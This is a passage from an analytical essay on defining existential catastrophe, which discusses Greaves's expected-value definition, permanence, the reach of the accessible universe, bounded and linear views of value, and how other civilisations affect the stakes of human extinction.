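Increasing existential hope and reducing the risk of a large loss often involve the same work. Suppose there is an even chance of some achievement that would make the future worth 100, and that the future would otherwise be worth 10. The expected value is 55. Success would raise it by 45 and failure would lower it by the same amount, so anyone who makes success more likely does both. But if success were already 95% likely, the expected value would be 95.5. Failure would then destroy about 90% of that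 value, while success would add less than 5% because it was already expected.

The word "event" also matters, because the absence of a good event may not count as a catastrophe. If life never begins on a planet where it might have, we could call that a catastrophe lasting billions of years, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen. Similarly, Greaves thinks the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth could be a eucatastrophe even if we would hesitate to call its permanent absence a catastrophe.

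### Whether the loss must be permanent

A loss can satisfy the inequality without lasting. Greaves illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. A powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century, more than are expected to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in unrelieved torment. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200. If the future would have been worth 100 and the torment is worth −150, the sadist has done more damage than extinction would have.

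Greaves nevertheless sees a reason to exclude this case. The dangers that worry people in practice would make things worse across humanity's whole future, and requiring permanence can draw attention to them. She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

Greaves counts a loss as permanent if, at every later time, the future from then on is worth much less than it would have been. The sadist's case no longer counts, because after 2200 the future is as good as ever, even though it will always be true that those people suffered. This definition may help sort disasters into kinds, but it doesn't make the torment any less bad, and anyone measuring the total loss has to include all of it.

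Permanence also raises the question of how long we should wait for a recovery. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) imagines survivors of an incurable pandemic who sleep in machines for a hundred thousand years, until the disease is gone. Some would call this a temporary extinction, while others would say humanity never went extinct. On Greaves's condition, it isn't an existential catastrophe if the sleepers wake to a future about as good as the one they postponed.

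A setback could last much longer and still be temporary. In a 2024 commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo argues that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if another intelligent species is likely to evolve on Earth. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average after an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%.

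That estimate is much more precise than the evidence behind it. Grilo starts from the 66 million years between that impact and the present, then doubles the figure to allow for further mass extinctions. But humans could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our history is poor evidence of how often that happens. His argument still shows that a permanence condition makes case B depend on biology. If he is right, a pandemic that kills everyone may only delay a valuable future, whereas a hostile AI that stayed in control could prevent any later species from taking over.

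In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) doubts that we can separate recoverable from unrecoverable states. Almost any setback leaves some chance of recovery, and on pessimistic assumptions humanity's chances may already be low enough for its present state to count as unrecoverable. Defenders of permanence can reply that permanence is also a matter of probability. They have to say this, because if permanence required certainty, the 1% chance of escaping the dictatorship would again prevent it from counting as an existential catastrophe.

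### Futures worse than extinction

A loss of expected value can be larger than the whole value of the future. If an event turns a future worth 100 into one worth −200, the loss is 300, three times the loss from extinction. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that there is almost certainly no limit to how bad a future can be, since we can always imagine adding more awful things to it. Greaves's definition puts such a future in the same category as extinction and distinguishes them only by the size of the loss.

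Akova describes a case in which extinction is the better option. Ecological collapse has left a small population with nothing but misery ahead. Everyone agrees to a painless death, and humanity never arises again. Akova suggests that it might even be wrong to prevent the extinction.

If the future is worth −10 and extinction is worth 0, Greaves's inequality stops making sense. Extinction would be a gain, or a loss of −10, so at the 90% threshold the right-hand side is −9. An event that changes nothing causes a drop of 0, which is greater than −9, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that improves the future from −10 to −5. Greaves doesn't intend the definition for such cases. She assumes premature extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who disagree need another benchmark. For example, someone who thinks extinction would be good because humans harm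 so many animals might compare losses with the value of human lives alone.

Her benchmark also does not account for how extinction happens. Akova thinks we should ask how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone planned the extinction, whether those who decided on it had the right to do so, and whether it is reversible. An expected-value definition can include any of these only if the person using it counts them as part of value.

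### Whose values, and how large a loss?

Another reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's announcement pointed out that, for Christians, conclusive proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax might count as an existential catastrophe. Using objective probabilities partly answers this, since the proof would only reveal what had always been true. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately let the user decide what is valuable, and they think it appropriate for people with different moral views to disagree about which events are catastrophes.

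Cremer and Kemp think this openness conceals a bias. In their view, researchers in the field tend to interpret "value" in terms of a hoped-for future of technological progress and expansion into space. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality may not see a long future without industry as terrible. The definitions also leave open how large the loss must be and how likely to be permanent, so two careful analysts could classify the same event differently. Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes and likelihood of catastrophes and extinction separately from the ethics of which futures are worth having.

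A purely descriptive definition would let people with opposite values agree on whether an existential catastrophe had happened. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) defines one as any near-future event that would drastically reduce the future population of the civilisation humans began. But people might still disagree about whether such an event was bad, and the definition would not count a dictatorship that filled the galaxy with miserable people. Greaves doubts that moving the disagreement in this way helps much. Scientists can already study the chance of a particular event without calling it an existential catastrophe. That answers the complaint about method fairly well, but not the worry that a small group decides which events deserve study.

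Greaves accepts that any choice of the threshold α is somewhat arbitrary, and thinks this suits a vague concept. But applying the threshold to each event separately can also miss large cumulative losses. Three events that each destroy 60% of the remaining expected value would reduce it from 100 to 40, then 16, then 6.4. At the 90% threshold, none of them is an existential catastrophe, though together they destroy almost 94% of the original expected value.

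A policy aimed only at losses above the threshold could also make things worse. Forethought imagines a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would still choose the government. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude in *Beyond existential risk* that there are important ways to improve the long-term future besides reducing existential risk. They propose paying attention to any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This figure is arbitrary too, but it is low enough to cover the decision about the world government.

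Finally, a future can count as a catastrophe and still be very good. Arepo notes that the usual concept includes a future in which civilisation lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads into space. Greaves's version doesn't always count such a future as a catastrophe, because it compares the future with what we could expect rather than with the best we could imagine. If we never had much chance of settling space, failing to do so may reduce expected value only slightly.

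A small chance of something enormous can make up most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a future worth 10,000 and a 99% chance of one worth 1. The expected value is about 101. An event that removes the small chance reduces it to 1, a loss of about 99%, even though there was a 99% chance that the future would have been worth 1 anyway. A reader of the 2015 announcement hesitated to call this a catastrophe. Someone replied that this is just what Bostrom had in mind, because a slim chance of settling the galaxy may account for most of the future's expected value.

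To avoid calling a good future a catastrophe, we could set a fixed standard and count only futures that fall below it. But then an event could destroy 99% of the expected value without counting as a catastrophe, as long as what remained met the standard. People who would be content with a happy Earth may prefer that result, but on the total view it leaves out nearly all the value at stake.

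## How large the accessible universe is, and whether value grows with it

How much humanity could gain by settling space depends partly on how far anyone from Earth could travel, which cosmologists can estimate fairly well. The value of the resources within that limit is harder to estimate. People who agree about the astronomy can still disagree about whether a happy civilisation on Earth would achieve half of the possible value or almost none of it.

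### Why the accessible universe has an edge

Distant galaxies are moving away from us because the space between us is expanding. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, but the gaps between groups keep growing. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, an unexplained "dark energy" makes this expansion accelerate. Distances between groups will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

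A map that shows every galaxy where it is today helps explain why this limits travel. Light moves through space at a constant speed, but as space stretches, each light year it crosses covers less of the map. If distances already doubled every 12 billion years, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion light years of the map during the first doubling, 4.3 billion during the second and 2.2 billion during the third. The total would approach 17.3 billion light years but never reach it. Space is currently expanding a little faster than this in proportion to its size, so the real limit is lower.

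Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of what we could ever affect at 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance, which he calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, extends 46.4 billion light years on the same scale and contains about 400 billion galaxies. Fewer than 5% of those galaxies are still within reach.

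The two distances add up to 62.9 billion light years, the farthest that light leaving at the Big Bang can ever travel on the map. Light from the Big Bang that passes Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light years and has 16.5 billion left. Each year the observable universe gains about 25 galaxies, while the accessible universe permanently loses about three.

We can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light, though many people, including some astrophysicists, have assumed we can't. Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away recede that fast, and the limit of what we can reach is farther out than that. Expanding space carries our signals along too, so a signal can sometimes catch up with the nearest of these galaxies.

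Losing three galaxies a year means losing only about one part in five billion of what we could reach. Ord calculates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the accessible galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain accessible. The slowness of these losses is one reason Bostrom thinks settling space safely matters more than settling it soon.

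All these figures assume that dark energy behaves as ΛCDM predicts. In ΛCDM, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, *w*, is exactly −1, and when Ord wrote, measurements put it within about 10% of that. If *w* is somewhat less negative, we could reach more galaxies, and at −1/3 the limit on our reach disappears, as Heyl also finds in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*. If *w* is below −1, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and civilisations may have much less time than these estimates assume.

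### How much a civilisation could settle

Spacecraft can't travel at the speed of light, so 20 billion galaxies is an upper limit on what humanity could settle. A craft that travelled steadily at half the speed of light would get half as far as light does, so it could reach an eighth of the volume, containing about 2.5 billion galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth of the volume.

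The expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, so maintaining that speed takes energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume that probes coast. They calculate how far a probe would get in an expanding universe, then multiply the volume within its reach by the average density of "bright" galaxies.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest distance, in billions of light years | Bright galaxies within reach |
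|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion |

At half the speed of light, their figure is about a twentieth of the 2.5 billion galaxies above. Most of the difference comes from coasting, which halves the distance reached and so cuts the volume to about an eighth. The rest comes mainly from leaving out fainter galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg also describe how humanity might launch these probes. Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector would power more mining, so on their assumptions dismantling the planet would take about 31 years. The collectors would then power the launch of at least two probes towards every reachable galaxy. The highest speed would require 40 probes per galaxy, because dust would destroy most of them on the longest journeys. Each probe would carry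 a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever came next. Launching fusion-powered probes at 80% of the speed of light would take about six hours of the Sun's energy, even if the collectors captured only a third of it.

The 30-gram figure is a guess, based partly on the fact that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. If the machine weighed 500 tons, the six hours would become 11,400 years, which is still brief on a cosmic scale. A later report, *Space races*, describes the 2013 plan as an existence proof, not an attempt to find the fastest method. But the proof relies on machines that nobody has built and that would have to work after millions or billions of years in intergalactic space. Ord adds that such journeys would be especially hard for flesh-and-blood humans.

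### From stars to lives

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed it has 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, 10²³ people could be alive at once. If the stars instead powered computers that ran human minds, the number would be 10³⁸.

To get the larger figure, he assumed that one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. An online encyclopaedia entry, *Astronomical waste*, spells out a further assumption, that consciousness and whatever else matters morally about a brain depend on how it functions. If they depend on what the brain is made of, the simulated minds might have neither.

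Bostrom extended the estimate to the whole accessible universe in his 2013 paper. His inputs imply about 3 × 10¹⁹ stars. For biological humans, he assumed that one star in a thousand has a habitable planet, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years:

3 × 10¹⁹ × 1/1,000 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 3 × 10³⁴ years of life

He rounded this down to 10³⁴. For digital minds, he assumed that stars last 5 billion years on average and that no new ones form:

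3 × 10¹⁹ × 10²⁵ × 5 × 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ years of life

At a hundred years each, that is about 10³² biological lives or 10⁵² digital ones.

Most of this gap comes from the use of starlight. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a billion people lived here, that would be about 200 million watts per person. Bostrom's digital minds share all the light from their star and get about 40 watts each, roughly twice what a human brain uses. He therefore has to assume that computers could run a mind, but not that they could do it on much less energy than biology does.

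Whether minds are digital or biological affects the total far more than the number of galaxies does. If 10²⁵ digital minds lived around the Sun for its remaining 5 billion years, the Solar System would contain 5 × 10³⁴ years of life. That is more than Bostrom's estimate for biological humans across the entire accessible universe.

The astronomy is less of a problem. Ord counts between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, many more than Bostrom, but most stars are dimmer than the Sun. He puts their combined light at about 10²⁰ times the Sun's, which is only about three times what Bostrom's figures imply.

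A civilisation might also get more out of the same matter. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Waiting could make computation more efficient, because the minimum energy to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. After 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since there may be no hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures, and other researchers dispute that waiting would help. Bostrom's later estimate of 10⁵⁸ digital lives is a million times his 2013 figure, so even the exponents in such estimates are uncertain.

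### If every galaxy counts as much as the last

These numbers describe what resources could support, and converting them into value requires a moral view. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare such views on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. The essay is part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025).

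On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value a civilisation could achieve. The total view is linear in practice, since a second galaxy used as well as the first would support the same amount of happiness again. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* explains that, for total utilitarians, enough happy people can produce any quantity of value, so there is no upper limit.

A civilisation that filled the Milky Way and used it perfectly would be worth one 20-billionth of the best future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use. The Sun produces about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight in the accessible universe, so even a perfect civilisation confined to the Solar System would be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ of the best future.

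Moorhouse and MacAskill test this with what they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people at a time live on Earth or nearby, free and wonderfully happy, with no war and very little suffering. They compare having this for certain with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A linear view favours the gamble, which by the figures above is worth at least 10¹⁵ times as much, although it ends in extinction 99,999 times out of 100,000. They acknowledge that this preference can seem fanatical.

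The tiny fractions can also make good futures sound bleak. In a *Better Futures* discussion thread, Fin Moorhouse warns against treating a future as barren because it achieves only a minute share of what was possible. People in common-sense utopia have excellent lives, and their world ranks so low on a linear view only because many more people could have had lives like theirs.

Settling every galaxy wouldn't guarantee a high score either. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources may create far more value than typical ones, just as a few experiences seem far better than the rest. A civilisation that spread everywhere but used its resources poorly could still lose most of the value it might have achieved.

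On a linear view, each group of galaxies adds its value separately, so it doesn't matter that the groups will eventually lose contact with one another. Someone who thinks a civilisation has to stay together for its achievements to count would expect much less value, because gathering the matter in one place would use up a lot of it as fuel. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that 35% of the reachable mass would be left on generous assumptions, and only 7.7% if the colonies had first spread out at nearly the speed of light.

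### If value levels off

Many people would rather say that value has an upper bound, so that further resources add less and less. Let *N* be the amount of flourishing in a future, measured in flourishing Earths, and suppose that its value is

V = N / (N + 1)

If the value of the future is capped at 1, and one happy Earth is worth 0.5 and ten are worth 0.91, then everything else in the accessible universe adds only the remaining 0.09. If humanity would otherwise have settled the galaxies, permanent confinement to a happy Earth would lose half the future's value, which is below Greaves's 90% threshold for an existential catastrophe. If value instead grew linearly with the number of happy Earths, the same confinement would be an existential catastrophe, because it would lose almost all of the future's value.

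Value can also have steeply diminishing returns without having an upper limit. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of lives adds one unit of value. The 10¹⁶ lives that Bostrom thinks Earth could support are worth 16 units, and his 10³² biological lives across the accessible universe are worth 32. Earth again provides half the value, with one in 10¹⁶ of the lives. If we use his 10⁵² digital lives, Earth's share falls to 31%.

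But we have to decide what the bound applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural choice is the value of the universe as a whole, and this largely undoes the advantage of having a bound. The universe is probably so large that it contains a vast number of other civilisations, most of them too far away for us ever to meet. Humanity could therefore change the total value only slightly, and over such a small range any smooth curve is almost straight.

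Suppose, for example, that the universe already contains a million units of flourishing, that humanity could add one more, and that value is N / (N + 1,000,000), where N is the total number of units. If humanity adds half a unit, it adds 50.00001% of the value that a full unit would add. Humanity's contribution has almost no diminishing returns, even though returns diminish sharply across the universe as a whole. Most of the value humanity could add therefore still lies beyond the Solar System.

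To avoid this, we could put the bound on the difference humanity makes. The value of a flourishing Earth then wouldn't depend on how many aliens exist. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that many versions of this view become extremely sensitive to small flaws. This happens when we bound good and bad things separately and subtract one total from the other.

If a civilisation has 10²⁰ Earths' worth of good and 100 Earths' worth of bad, and we apply N / (N + 1) to each, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad about −0.99. The whole civilisation is then worth about 0.01, even though it has only one part bad for every 10¹⁸ parts good. A single Earth with 1% as much bad as good would be worth 0.49, although its flaws are far worse in proportion. Someone who accepted this formula would therefore have good reason to keep humanity on Earth.

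We could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound. The large civilisation would then be worth nearly 1 and the single Earth just under 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views are too narrow a class to rely on and have serious problems of their own. They conclude that a near-best future is probably a small target on most plausible views. Someone who is sure that common-sense utopia beats the 0.001% gamble can reasonably reply that this judgement is more secure than any of the formulas.

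### Why the measure stops at the edge

The total-value measure counts changes in value, and we can't cause any change outside the accessible universe. Let O be the value of everything outside. If the value inside is 100 when humanity survives and 40 when it doesn't, the totals are 100 + O and 40 + O, so the difference is 60 whatever O is. This holds even if visitors arrive from outside, because any effect we have on them happens inside the accessible universe.

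This works only if value adds up place by place. If the total value of the universe is bounded, O affects how much humanity's contribution is worth, as it did in the example with a million units. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention acausal trade, in which civilisations that can never exchange signals act on predictions of what the others would do. If such trade is possible, our choices might in some sense matter beyond the edge of the reachable universe, even though we cause nothing there.

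Leaving out O is especially useful if the universe is infinite. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* calls an infinite universe a reasonable default view because nobody has found evidence of an edge or of space curving back on itself. Ord leaves the question open but says the universe is very probably much larger than any region we could see or reach.

Suppose there are infinitely many inhabited planets, each worth 1. Their total value is infinite, and it remains infinite after a misaligned AI takes over 20 billion galaxies. The fraction of value lost is zero. The same is true of a pandemic that kills all humans, so we couldn't rank such disasters by the total value that remains or by the share.

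If there are infinitely many planets with good lives, each worth 1, and infinitely many with bad lives, each worth −1, their total value depends on the order in which we count them. If we alternate between good and bad planets, starting with a good one, the running total never rises above 1. If we count two good planets for every bad one, it grows without limit. Both methods eventually count every planet, because we never run out of either kind. We can't tell which order is right, since the universe seems to have no centre to count from.

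We can avoid this by comparing two outcomes place by place and adding up only the differences. Outside the accessible universe, every difference is zero. Inside, there are finitely many galaxies and probably a finite amount of life. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that material beings with feelings are unlikely to last forever in any universe.

The problem returns if ΛCDM is wrong and *w* is above −1/3. In that case the reachable universe has no edge, and Ord thinks a civilisation might just be able to perform an infinite amount of computation. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value makes the expected value of the future infinite. Greaves's test then breaks down, because a dictatorship that cut this chance to one in a trillion would leave the expected value infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

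Bounding value, for example by setting it to N / (N + 1) for N flourishing Earths, would keep the expected value finite. But if the bound applies to the whole universe, and there are already infinitely many flourishing Earths, then value has already reached its limit and nothing humanity did could change it.

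## Humanity's contribution or the total: whose value counts

Suppose other civilisations in the accessible universe will create 900 units of value whatever happens on Earth, and humanity would add another 100. If humanity dies out and nobody uses the resources it leaves behind, the total is 900 instead of 1,000. We can describe the loss as all of humanity's contribution, as 100 units, or as 10% of the total.

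Other civilisations might take over half of those resources and use them as well as humanity would have. Humanity's contribution would still be gone, but the net loss would be only 50 units, or 5% of the total.

More generally, let H be the value humanity would create and O the value that others will create regardless. Let r be the recovered share, the fraction of humanity's resources that others would use if humanity vanished, and let a be the value they would get from each unit of resources, with humanity's set at 1. If humanity dies out, then

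humanity's contribution lost = H

net loss = H × (1 − ra)

share of the total lost = H × (1 − ra) / (H + O)

O appears only in the last formula. A universe full of other civilisations may still reduce the net loss, but only because one of them is more likely to be close enough to use the empty space, which raises r.

### Why the usual definitions refer to humanity

Ord defines existential catastrophe by humanity's potential, but his idea of value also includes the environment, other animals and creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument (discussed in MichaelA, 2020, *Existential risks are not just about humanity*). If humanity fails, the capacity to work out what is best and push the world towards it may vanish.

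Humanity's contribution therefore depends on who brings value about, not on who enjoys it. If humans would one day have cured a painful disease on an alien planet, the aliens' relief counts toward humanity's contribution and is lost if humans go extinct. The 900 units in the example don't count toward it, because the aliens would have had them anyway.

Ord's reason is weaker if there are moral agents we don't know about. Michael Aird, who wrote under the username MichaelA, describes three ways they could arise independently of us. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we die out. One might also evolve here if we moved elsewhere and left the planet habitable. Or intelligent life may already exist on other planets, or appear there later.

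For this reason, Aird considers defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe. He rejects this definition because human extinction wouldn't necessarily qualify. To tell whether it did, we would have to know how likely other moral agents are and what they would do with "our part" of the universe. In the example, extinction leaves at least 90% of the total value in place, so it wouldn't qualify even if other agents recovered none of the lost value.

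He keeps a definition like Ord's, based on the potential of humanity or its descendants to bring about valuable outcomes, and admits that it has strange implications of its own. An existential catastrophe might not be overwhelmingly bad, or bad at all, if other civilisations would make good use of our part of the universe. It might also be worse than we would expect if they would use it to do harm. With this definition, we can call human extinction an existential catastrophe without knowing about other civilisations, though we still need to know about them to say how bad it would be. This is convenient because people can agree on which disasters to study without first agreeing about aliens.

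Aird doubts that other moral agents should make much practical difference to how strongly we value reducing existential risk, because they may not exist, their effects could be good or bad, and other considerations seem to matter far more. But the possible good and bad effects cancel out only if they are equal in expectation. If others are equally likely to add 50 units of value or subtract 50, the expected recovery is zero and we can ignore it. If they have a 70% chance of adding 50 and a 30% chance of subtracting 50, the expected recovery is 20, and the expected loss from extinction is 80 units rather than 100.

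### What Greaves's definition leaves out

Greaves also rejects measuring the loss as a share of the total value. If all life from Earth died out while an unrelated alien civilisation lived on elsewhere, she would still call this an existential catastrophe. She says we are interested in the absolute loss, not the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense". Her own definition uses a fraction, but a fraction of the value of humanity's future, so the aliens' 900 units don't reduce the fraction lost when we go extinct.

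She measures the value of humanity's future by what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure leaves out aliens we never meet, but it counts aliens who would settle the space we left empty, because whether they settle there depends on whether we survive. If humanity's contribution is 100 units and others would recover half of it, painless extinction loses 50 units, so humanity's future is worth 50 on this definition rather than 100.

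Painless extinction therefore destroys 100% of the value of humanity's future, however much others recover, unless they would recover everything. Partial recovery makes extinction less bad, but no less an existential catastrophe. If others would recover everything, humanity's future is worth nothing on this definition, so extinction causes no loss that could serve as a benchmark.

Recovery also affects how we should judge a disappointing future. Suppose that humanity survives and settles its whole region, but uses it badly and creates 40 units of value instead of 100. The net loss is 60, compared with 50 for extinction. Survival is worse than extinction here because others would have created more value in half the region than humanity creates in all of it. Greaves's test counts any loss above 90% of the loss from extinction, so this future is the result of an existential catastrophe. If we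 counted only humanity's own contribution, 40% of it would remain and the test would not be met.

### A catastrophe that spares humanity

Every disaster discussed so far begins with a loss to humanity, but vacuum decay could destroy other civilisations and leave us unharmed. In this hypothetical event, empty space in one place falls into a more stable state, and the change spreads in all directions at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

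Because the universe is expanding, a bubble of this kind would never reach us if it started far enough away. A probe that leaves Earth now at nearly the speed of light can travel at most 16.5 billion light years. If it sets off vacuum decay after 10 billion, the bubble can cover only the remaining 6.5 billion, so it never reaches Earth. The same is true of any bubble the probe sets off beyond 8.25 billion light years, the halfway point.

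Suppose a distant bubble destroys 600 of the 900 units of value that other civilisations would have created, and none of humanity's 100. The table compares this with other disasters, assuming that others would recover half of humanity's contribution wherever they could. The misaligned AI is the one from case C. It occupies humanity's region and keeps everyone else out.

| Event | Humanity's contribution lost | Net loss | Share of the total lost | Net loss relative to painless extinction |
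|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 100 | 50 | 5% | 1 |
| Humanity settles its region but uses it badly | 60 | 60 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Misaligned AI occupies the region and creates nothing | 100 | 100 | 10% | 2 |
| Distant vacuum decay with a natural cause | 0 | 600 | 60% | 12 |

By humanity's contribution, the vacuum decay is not a catastrophe at all. By net loss, it is 12 times as bad as human extinction.

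The verbal and mathematical versions of Greaves's definition give different answers. Her preferred wording refers to the permanent loss of a large fraction of "the expected value of humanity". Humanity has lost nothing here, so the vacuum decay doesn't seem to count as an existential catastrophe. But her inequality compares the expected values of whole possible worlds. The world is worth 1,000 without the decay, 400 with it, and 950 if humanity goes painlessly extinct. The decay therefore lowers the value by 600, far more than 90% of the 50 that extinction would destroy, so it does count.

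The two readings give the same result for most disasters because any value that is the same in both worlds cancels out. They differ when the disaster happens to the aliens, because the aliens' 900 units are then no longer the same in both worlds.

The cause of the decay also matters. If a human probe will set it off, immediate human extinction would prevent it. The world would be worth 950 without humanity and 400 with it, so humanity's future would be worth −550. Setting off the decay turns a future worth 50 into one worth −550, which fits Greaves's wording after all. If the decay has a natural cause, our extinction wouldn't prevent it, and it counts only under the inequality.

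Greaves introduces human extinction as plausibly a massive catastrophe by impartial standards. An impartial person who could prevent either human extinction or the distant decay would prevent the decay, because it destroys far more. Only the inequality matches that judgement, which is a reason not to keep the wording and call the natural decay something else. The wording is still useful for describing the dangers that people on Earth now face, since we know of no way to prevent a disaster in a distant galaxy.

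### Whether being alone raises the stakes

The table's last two numerical columns rank the disasters in the same order because each share is the net loss divided by the same 1,000 units. The share starts to matter when we compare universes with different totals, for example when we ask whether human extinction is worse if we are alone than if we have many neighbours.

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, separates a thing's value from its significance, which is how much attention it deserves when we also consider everything else of value. A tragedy that fills pages of a local newspaper may deserve only a footnote in a history of the county, although it is no less tragic. Pain is equally bad in a tiny universe and a vast one, because its badness depends on how it feels. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees that the size of the universe doesn't reduce the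 intrinsic value of anything in it.

Kahane argues that only other things of value can reduce our significance. Empty space and lifeless planets don't, though many people feel insignificant when they think about how large the universe is. If there is no life elsewhere, we and the other animals on Earth may be all that matters in the universe, and our efforts to avert disaster take on "a cosmic urgency". But Kahane (2016), in *Anybody Out There?*, thinks our disappearance would be no more than "a sad footnote" if the universe is full of intelligent life.

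Being alone could raise the stakes of our extinction for two reasons. First, nobody else could recover what we leave behind, so in the example the net loss is 100 units instead of 50. Second, our 100 units would be the entire total rather than a tenth of it. This second reason makes our extinction more significant in Kahane's sense, but it doesn't change how much value is lost.

The second reason is a poor guide to how hard we should try to survive. A doctor with one patient has as much reason to save her in a country of a billion people as on a small island. Kahane thinks that each of us is already insignificant among billions of other people, but nobody concludes that murder has become less bad as the population has grown. An observer who could help any civilisation in the universe might have to divide their attention, but neglecting ourselves would not help civilisations we will never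 reach.

To calculate expected value, we need only estimate how likely it is that we are alone. This answers a reader of Kahane's 2016 essay who objected that nobody could ever confirm that we are, because we would have to search the entire universe. Suppose we have 100 units of value, with a 50% chance that we are alone and a 50% chance that others have another 900. Assume for simplicity that others would recover none of the value we lose. Our extinction then destroys 100 units in either case.

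The share of value lost is harder to calculate. Our extinction would destroy 100% of the total if we are alone and 10% if we are not, an average of 55%. But the expected total is 550 units, and the 100 units we would lose are only 18% of that. Anyone who wants to minimise the share lost has to choose between these calculations. On the first, preventing our extinction is ten times as important if we are alone, even though it saves 100 units in either case.

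The share also depends on what goes into the total. Another reader asked whether aliens so far away that they can never affect us, or we them, could make us any less important. If they could, our share might be close to zero even if the accessible universe is empty apart from us. Kahane raises a similar problem about natural beauty: if a canyon has value even when nobody sees it, the canyons on countless lifeless planets might together outweigh everything that happens to us. He considers this absurd, and thinks we should either deny that unseen canyons have value or say that no amount of such value can outweigh the value of thinking and feeling beings. Neither the aliens nor the canyons affect the net loss from our extinction, as long as our extinction leaves them unchanged.

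Kahane also thinks rarity can make a thing more valuable. A broken antique statue is worth more if few others like it survive, and intelligence may be worth more if it exists only on Earth. If he is right, the existence of other civilisations changes humanity's own value as well as its share of the total. We then couldn't find the value of the universe by adding up what each civilisation would be worth on its own.

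### When other lives change what humanity adds

On the total view, other civilisations affect the value of saving humanity only if they would behave differently in our absence. If we never interact, ten billion good human lives add the same value whether the rest of the universe is empty or full. Philosophers call such a view separable, meaning that when we compare two outcomes, we can ignore everyone who exists in both with the same welfare.

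The average view, on which the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, isn't separable. Suppose there are 900 aliens, each with a welfare of 8. Adding 100 humans with a welfare of 5 lowers the average from 8 to 7.7, so it makes the world worse. If the aliens had a welfare of 2, adding the same humans would raise the average from 2 to 2.3. On the total view, the humans add 500 in both cases.

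In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas show that the average view gives more weight to human survival than people often think if there are enough lives that our choices don't affect. They call these lives the background population. But if humans are alone, doubling the number of future people doesn't change the average, provided they are just as happy.

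Let Z be the size of the background population and c its average welfare. If we add F people with an average welfare of f, the overall average changes by

F × (f − c) / (F + Z)

When Z is much larger than F, the denominator barely depends on F. The change is nearly proportional to F × (f − c), so doubling the number of people almost doubles the change. Suppose the background population is a million beings with a welfare of 2. Adding 100 people with a welfare of 5 raises the average by about 0.0003, and adding 200 raises it by about 0.0006.

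In this situation, the average view implies nearly the same choices as a critical-level view, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level, here the average welfare of the background population.

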